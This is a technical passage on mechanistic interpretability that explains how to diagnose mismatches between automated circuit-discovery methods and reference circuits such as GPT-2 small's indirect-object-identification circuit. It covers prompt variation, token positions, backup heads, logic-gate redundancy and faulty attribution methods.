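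Before investigating a disagreement with an earlier analysis, the researcher needs two measurements. The first is how much the method's circuits overlap when it is rerun on fresh prompts of the same kind. If the mismatch with the earlier analysis is no larger than this sampling variation, it needs no further explanation. The second is the faithfulness of the method's circuit on the prompts used to find it. If faithfulness is close to zero, the circuit doesn't explain even the data it came from, and the researcher can go straight to looking for a fault in the method.

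### Different prompts or token positions

Small changes to a prompt can change the circuit. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* reports how well circuits found on one version of IOI work on another. The circuits contain 5% of GPT-2 small's edges, chosen by EAP-IG or by exact edge patching. In this table, "transferred" is the faithfulness of a circuit found on the other version, and "own" is that of a circuit found on the version being tested:

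| Found on → tested on | EAP-IG, transferred | EAP-IG, own | Exact patching, transferred | Exact patching, own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer named first → answer named second | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.94 |
| Answer named second → answer named first | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Two people → three people | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 1.06 |
| Three people → two people | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Names → letters | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
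| Letters → names | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.94 |

The versions in the first two rows differ only in whether the sentence begins "When Mary and John" or "When John and Mary". A circuit found on the first version performs much worse on the second, but a circuit found on the second works nearly as well on the first as the first version's own circuit. Exact patching gives the same asymmetry, so EAP-IG's approximation isn't the cause. The second version's circuit may contain most of what the first version requires, plus something extra.

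Replacing the names with "Person X" and "Person Y" causes losses in both directions. The two EAP-IG circuits have an edge IoU of 0.30, compared with 0.58 for circuits found on separate halves of the same version. GPT-2 small gets 99.8% of the letter prompts right, but it may do the task differently. Those prompts end with "Person", so the model could look up which letters followed that word earlier, a shortcut that isn't available with ordinary names.

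The paper reports tests of 136 pairs of versions across four tasks and three models. Both circuits transferred in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in seven. A transfer counted as a failure only if the loss was larger than resampling the test prompts could explain.

A reference that pools several templates can cause a different kind of mismatch. When the same paper mixed IOI prompts with an equal number of prompts that continue a repeated sequence, EAP-IG returned one circuit for GPT-2 small with a faithfulness of 0.63 on both tasks. The circuit for IOI alone scored only 0.24 on sequences, and the circuit for sequences alone scored −0.47 on IOI. In the mixed circuit, 39% of the edges appeared only in the IOI circuit, 32% only in the sequence circuit, and 27% in both. If the mixed circuit were the reference, a method that returned the IOI circuit would have a recall of about 0.66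 despite making no mistake on IOI. The reference's high faithfulness would not reveal this problem.

The hand-found IOI circuit also behaves differently on altered prompts. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, added a clause that repeats the other name, such as "Mary was happy", just before "John gave a drink to". The algorithm that Wang and colleagues described should fail here, because dropping every repeated name leaves none. They also tried a version that mentions Mary three times. The table gives the average logit differences:

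| Prompt | Full model | IOI circuit | Circuit as a share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Mary named twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Mary named three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The circuit does much better than the model whose behaviour it should explain. Nainani and colleagues trace this to the ablation. The circuit includes paths into the Duplicate Token Heads only from the second "John", because no other token mattered there on the original prompts. Ablating everything outside the circuit therefore removes the second "Mary" from these heads' input, so the circuit always suppresses "John". In the full model, one S-Inhibition Head divides its attention between the two repeated names.

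The new circuits found on the altered prompts have all the same heads as the original circuit, with extra edges from the added words. They share 92% and 85% of their edges with the original. A method run on these prompts should return the extra edges, but a comparison with the original circuit would wrongly count them as false positives.

Token positions can create a mismatch even when the prompts are identical. The IOI reference specifies heads at particular positions, while EAP usually sums an edge's scores over all positions. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, describe two errors this can cause. An edge that scores 100 at one position and −100 at another totals 0 and ranks last despite its large effects. An edge that scores 1.5 at each of two positions, for a total of 3, outranks one that scores 2 at a single position and 0 elsewhere.

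Both errors change which edges rank highest in GPT-2 small. On IOI, Haklay and colleagues found that letting scores cancel across positions replaced 17.1% of the top 1% of edges, while changing only the sample of prompts replaced 3.9%. Adding up small effects instead of taking the largest one replaced 17.5%, compared with 3.6% for a new sample of prompts.

Their method, position-aware edge attribution patching, scores each edge separately at each position and adds edges for the information that attention carries between positions. To handle sentences of different lengths, it groups words into labelled spans, so "war" and "Black Plague" can both be labelled as the subject. On the greater-than task, its circuits had far fewer edges than ordinary EAP circuits and were about as faithful. Part of this reduction comes from how they count edges, since a circuit without positions has to include each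 of its edges at every token.

To test whether a disagreement comes from differences in setup, the researcher reruns the method with the reference analysis's prompts, corrupted inputs and positions, then scores both circuits on both sets of prompts. If the new circuit overlaps with the reference circuit as much as the method's own reruns overlap with each other, the original disagreement came from the different setups. If the reference analysis pools several templates, the researcher should also run the method on each template separately.

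Clustering prompts by their attribution scores can suggest groups when nobody knows how to divide them. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery* tried this on the seven pairs of versions for which neither circuit transferred. The clusters separated the two versions in all seven pairs, but the circuits found on those clusters clearly specialized in different versions for only four. On the other pairs, clustering wasn't consistently better than random grouping, so the groups it suggests still need to be tested.

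### Heads against features

If the prompts match, the analyses may still disagree because they describe the same mechanism in different units. For example, if the reference lists attention heads and the method returns autoencoder features, the two have no items in common, so any overlap score depends on how one is converted into the other.

For features in the residual stream, part of the conversion is simple arithmetic. A feature's input is a weighted sum over the residual stream, which is itself a sum of component outputs, so the input splits into one contribution per head and MLP layer if we ignore layer normalisation. Suppose a feature for the repeated name has an input of 8, of which 5 comes from a Duplicate Token Head, 2 from an MLP layer and 1 from everything else. It would be reasonable to match this feature to the head.

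The match is only partial, because a head can write to many features. One may encode which name is repeated, while others concern grammar or position. Ablating the head removes what it writes to all of them, so the effect can be large even if ablating the one feature that the method found has a small effect.

An intervention is a better test than a list of matches. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 3.5, which drops to 0.5 when the researcher replaces the outputs of the reference heads with their corrupted values. The researcher then repeats the run with the discovered features held at their clean values, and the logit difference recovers to 2.9. The features restore (2.9 − 0.5)/(3.5 − 0.5) = 80% of what the heads contributed, so the two analyses largely agree. If the features restore almost nothing, the disagreement is real. The researcher should also repeat the test with an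 equal number of other active features as a control.

Converting to coarser units can also hide a real mismatch. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested circuits in two ways, one keeping only the selected edges and the other keeping every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected edge. Keeping the extra edges raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Two circuits can therefore have the same components but differ in connections that affect whether they work. If the reference has reliable edges, the comparison should use them.

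### Redundancy: backup heads and logic gates

A method can miss part of a reference circuit because other components make that part look unnecessary. The best-known examples are the backup heads in the IOI circuit, which take over when researchers knock out the Name Mover Heads.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, analyse redundancy with logic gates. Suppose that nodes A and B both feed a third node. In this table, 1 means that a node carries its clean signal and 0 means that it carries the corrupted one. The last three columns give the output of the third node for an AND gate, an OR gate and an ADDER gate, which sums its inputs:

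| A | B | AND | OR | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The top row is a clean run. Corrupting A alone lowers the output of the AND and ADDER gates, but the OR gate stays at 1. Corrupting B alone also leaves the OR gate at 1. A method that removes one input at a time therefore gives both of the OR gate's inputs a score of zero, although removing both would stop the signal.

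Restoring one input to the corrupted run in the bottom row has the opposite weakness, since it misses the AND gate.

ACDC finds half of this OR gate because it doesn't put back the edges it removes. Once it has removed A's edge, B is the only working input, so corrupting B now changes the output and ACDC keeps B's edge. The order in which ACDC tests the edges determines which one it keeps. Methods that learn a mask also tend to keep just one edge, since adding the other makes the circuit larger without making it more faithful.

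Chen and colleagues conclude that methods based on linear estimates miss OR gates completely. Plain EAP does miss them, because it takes its gradient where both inputs are on and the output is flat. EAP-IG doesn't always miss them, because it also takes gradients partway to the corrupted input. It gave both inputs a non-zero score in the earlier example, min(a + b, 1), which is an OR gate.

According to Chen and colleagues, the smallest fully faithful circuit contains every edge of the AND and ADDER gates but only one edge from each OR gate. A method that finds this circuit will therefore have imperfect recall when the reference includes every edge of an OR gate. Suppose a reference has ten edges, with four feeding a single OR gate and six feeding AND or ADDER gates. The smallest faithful circuit has seven edges, so a method that finds it has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.7. The three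 missing edges are redundant, and the method hasn't misjudged their individual effects.

Chen and colleagues recover all three kinds of gate by running a discovery method twice, once removing clean signals and once restoring them. Edges found only by removal belong to AND gates, edges found only by restoration belong to OR gates, and edges found both ways belong to ADDER gates. This method works only if the two runs are equally strict. If one run keeps fewer edges, some ADDER edges will appear in only one circuit and be mistaken for AND or OR edges, so they also measure how well the runs are aligned. In their experiments, OR gates typically joined backup paths for the same function, while AND gates joined functions that the task needed together.

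A backup head differs from an ordinary input to an OR gate because its own output changes when the main head is removed. Suppose the main head, A, outputs 1, and the backup, B, outputs 0 while A is present. Removing A raises B's output to 1, so the total stays at 1. If the experimenter holds B at 0, removing A lowers the total to 0, which reveals A's role.

Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, build a discovery method on this idea. They call the components that they hold fixed witnesses, a term from the philosophy of causation. The effect of a set of components M, with witnesses W held fixed, is

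$$Y(a, M(a), W(a)) - Y(a, M(a'), W(a))$$

where a is the clean prompt, a′ is the corrupted prompt, and Y is the logit difference. M(a′) means that the components in M take the values they have on the corrupted prompt. The witnesses all come later in the model than M, and they keep their clean values in both terms, so they can't compensate for the change.

Holding B fixed doesn't reveal every kind of redundancy. If A and B are both at 1 on a clean run and feed an OR gate, holding B at 1 keeps the output at 1 whatever happens to A. Only removing both shows that they matter:

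| Experiment | OR gate, both inputs on | Backup that turns on when needed |
|---|---|---|
| Remove A | No effect | No effect |
| Remove A, hold B at its clean value | No effect | Output falls to 0 |
| Remove A and B | Output falls to 0 | Output falls to 0 |

The method, JuntaLearner, therefore patches sets of heads and holds others fixed. At each step, it adds random noise to each head's score, patches the k heads with the highest resulting scores, and holds some later heads, chosen at random, at their clean values. It then measures how much the logit difference falls and adjusts the scores to favour sets that cause larger drops. The value of k starts large so that the method can detect heads that matter only in combination, and shrinks during training to separate the important heads from the rest.

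Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested JuntaLearner on five tasks in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Removing its circuits damaged the task more than removing those found by EAP, EAP-IG and a newer attribution method, and JuntaLearner performed at least as well as exact patching of single heads. Since its training directly rewards damage, this comparison favours JuntaLearner. It also beat the attribution methods after subtracting the average damage to other tasks, which is a more independent result. In these experiments it ranks only attention heads, so it can't find a backup in an MLP layer. The benefit of the witnesses varied by model and was largest in Qwen3.

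When a method misses a component of the reference circuit, the researcher can run the three experiments in the table on that component. The components in the method's own circuit are good candidates to remove alongside the missed one. If the missed component matters only when others are removed with it, redundancy explains why the method left it out. But a small effect with later heads held fixed doesn't prove that a component is unimportant, because holding those heads fixed also blocks any contribution that normally passes through them.

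### Several circuits or one mechanism

Whole circuits can be redundant, as well as individual components. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* argues that one task can have several structurally different circuits, each faithful, sparse and complete. This challenges the assumption that each task has a unique or nearly unique circuit.

To find such circuits, the paper trains a mask over GPT-2 small's edges, then searches again with a penalty for reusing edges from the first result. For IOI, this produced circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges. With all other edges set to zero, each circuit ranked the right name above the wrong one on every prompt. The two circuits share only 96 edges (an IoU of 4.1%), which is still about twice the 46 or so edges (1.9%) that two random sets of these sizes would share.

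Further searches found 20 good circuits, and the set of edges common to all of them kept shrinking. The paper also reports an IOI circuit with just three edges. Excluding any one of the three still left other good circuits, so none was indispensable. The paper distinguishes these alternative circuits from backup heads, which stay largely inactive until something else fails, and argues that the alternatives coexist in the normal model.

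One of its own results complicates that claim. When the researchers removed the smaller IOI circuit and kept all the other edges, including 1,193 of the larger circuit's 1,289, accuracy fell to 46.2%, about the same as guessing between the two names. Either the 96 shared edges are crucial, or the thousands of other edges interfere with what is left of the larger circuit. In both cases, the larger circuit does not take over the task when the smaller one is removed from the full model.

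Perfect accuracy also doesn't show that a circuit works the way the model does. For example, a single head that attended equally to every word and lowered the logit of each word it read would always favour "Mary" in an ordinary IOI sentence where "John" appears twice and "Mary" once. It would fail on the sentences by Nainani and colleagues in which both names appear twice, whereas GPT-2 small still prefers the right name in about 89% of them. Running the alternative circuits on those sentences would be an easy way to look for such shortcuts.

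*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* supports the opposite interpretation, that circuits can look different and still compute the same thing. The circuits it found for copying common and rare tokens differed in structure, but edges found for only one frequency band also helped on the others. Swapping internal activations between bands showed that their representations were interchangeable. The paper calls the misleading structural differences "phantom specialization".

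A failure to find specialisation could just mean that the tests were too weak to detect it. The researchers therefore trained small transformers on a task in which a cue indicates whether to copy from the prompt or recall a memorised answer. Ablations confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the same discovery tests detected the difference. For the copying task, the transfer test had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points on a circuit's own band, depending on the model. The tests could still have missed specialisation in individual features or at particular token positions.

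The two papers, which share an author, agree that discovery methods don't return a unique circuit, but disagree about whether different circuits represent different mechanisms. They also obtained their circuits differently. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* changed the input tokens and let ACDC choose edges as usual, while *All Circuits Lead to Rome* deliberately searched for circuits that differed from each other. Ordinary runs may therefore share a core that a targeted search can mostly avoid.

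Four tests help to decide between the two interpretations for a particular pair of circuits:

| Test | One mechanism | Different mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Run both circuits on altered prompts | They fail on the same prompts | They fail on different prompts |
| Keep only the edges they share | Most of the performance remains | Performance collapses |
| Copy corresponding activations from one circuit's run into the other's | The answer stays right | The answer breaks |
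| Remove one circuit from the full model | The behaviour stops | The behaviour continues, perhaps less well |

No single test is decisive. For example, removing one of two different mechanisms would also stop the behaviour if both depended on the same early head. For the pair of IOI circuits, the removal result suggests that they share a mechanism, and the obvious next experiment is to run the 96 shared edges alone. For IOI with names and with letters, the failure to transfer in either direction suggests that the mechanisms differ at least in part.

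A researcher who finds two working circuits should also repeat the search in a scrambled model. If the search succeeds there too, finding a second circuit in the trained model means little.

### An incomplete or wrong reference

Once the researcher has ruled out these explanations, they have a reason to doubt the reference. A published circuit makes separate claims about which components matter, how they connect and what they do, and one of these can be wrong even if the others are right. With the altered IOI prompts, for example, the new circuits included all the heads that Wang and colleagues listed, so that part of the reference held up. But the edges were incomplete for the new prompts, and the rule of dropping every repeated name couldn't explain the model's answers.

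A researcher can test whether the reference is incomplete by removing it from the full model together with the components that only the method found. Suppose removing the reference alone lowers the logit difference from 3.5 to 0.9, and also removing four heads that only the method found lowers it to 0.2. If removing four random heads from the same layers instead leaves it at 0.85, the heads the method found were probably doing part of the task. Without this comparison, the drop to 0.2 might only reflect the damage that any further ablation would cause.

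For components that appear only in the reference circuit, the researcher runs the reverse test, removing each one and checking whether performance changes, both with the rest of the circuit intact and with possible backups removed. If performance doesn't change in either case, the component may not belong in the circuit. In the Docstring circuit, two of the heads that ACDC missed turned out to be irrelevant in this way.

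Researchers risk correcting the reference until it agrees with the method. They should therefore decide beforehand what would count as an error in the reference, and check for it on prompts not used in the discovery. Evidence from another kind of analysis is better still. For example, the weights of a disputed head may show directly whether it copies names.

### A faulty method

The remaining explanation is that the method gives the wrong answer to the question it was meant to answer. In a clear example, *Data-driven Circuit Discovery* ran EAP on seven kinds of IOI prompt in GPT-2 small and kept 5% of the edges. Six of the seven circuits had a faithfulness below 0.3 on the same kind of prompt they came from, and one scored −0.85.

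With the same number of edges, exact patching found circuits with a faithfulness of 0.87 to 1.06, and EAP-IG found circuits with a faithfulness of 0.52 to 0.85. Faithful circuits of this size therefore existed and EAP missed them, so the model and the prompts don't explain its failure. The paper rightly draws no conclusions about mechanisms from the EAP circuits.

Hanna and colleagues found that EAP circuits reached a faithfulness of about 0.6 on IOI in the same model, with fewer edges, so we can't yet conclude that attribution in general is at fault. The difference could come from the corrupted prompts, the rule for turning scores into a circuit, or a bug.

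Exact patching can narrow down the cause. Full patching is expensive, but the researcher needs it only for the edges on which the method and the reference disagree:

- If the exact effects support the reference and contradict the scores, the estimate is wrong, perhaps because of saturation.
- If the exact effects agree with the scores but the resulting circuit fails, the fault probably lies in how the method selects and combines edges, or in relying on single patches when components interact.
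- If the exact effects agree with the scores and the circuit works, the method has done what it claims, and the researcher should go back to redundancy or the reference.

Researchers can catch simple bugs, such as reading activations from the wrong layer, by running the circuit-discovery method on a model with a built-in circuit. The diagnosis is convincing once they can name the fault, fix it and show that the mismatch shrinks. Calling the method unreliable isn't a diagnosis, because it doesn't predict which edges will be wrong.

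### Working one mismatch through to a verdict

Vaidyanathan and colleagues scored the heads of GPT-2 small on IOI by exact patching, leaving all other heads free to respond. The backup Name Mover Heads had an effect of 0.74 and the primary ones only 0.14. This does not match the reference analysis, in which the primary heads perform the task and the backups take over when the primary heads fail. A recovery check that kept only the highest-scoring heads could return the backups and miss the primary heads, which would look like a serious failure.

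The prompts are an unlikely cause of the disagreement. Wang and colleagues saw the same weak effect on their own sentences, where knocking out the Name Mover Heads lowered the logit difference by 5%, or about 0.18. The units don't explain the disagreement either, since both analyses rank attention heads by their effect on the logit difference.

If the heads are redundant, the primary heads should have a larger effect than the backups once later heads can't compensate. With witnesses included, the primary heads' effect rose from 0.14 to 1.16 and the backups' fell from 0.74 to 0.60, as expected. This reversal doesn't require a second circuit, because both groups already belong to the reference and their interaction explains it.

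The reference may still need a small correction. If the backups did nothing while the primary heads were working, patching only the backups should have had no effect, but the effect was 0.74. Some of this could come from the corrupted activations, which may push the model towards another name, but these heads probably do more on an ordinary run than the word "backup" suggests. The case for the primary heads is secure, because their weights show that they copy names.

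The patching was exact, so gradient error can't explain the disagreement. It correctly measured what happens when some heads change and the others respond, but it would be a mistake to treat that measurement as a ranking of which heads normally perform the task. The disagreement is therefore due to redundancy among the heads. The reference's list of heads doesn't need to change, but the role of the backup heads should be re-examined. A method that scores heads one at a time shouldn't be expected to rank the Name Mover Heads correctly, even if it is an attribution method that estimates those scores perfectly.
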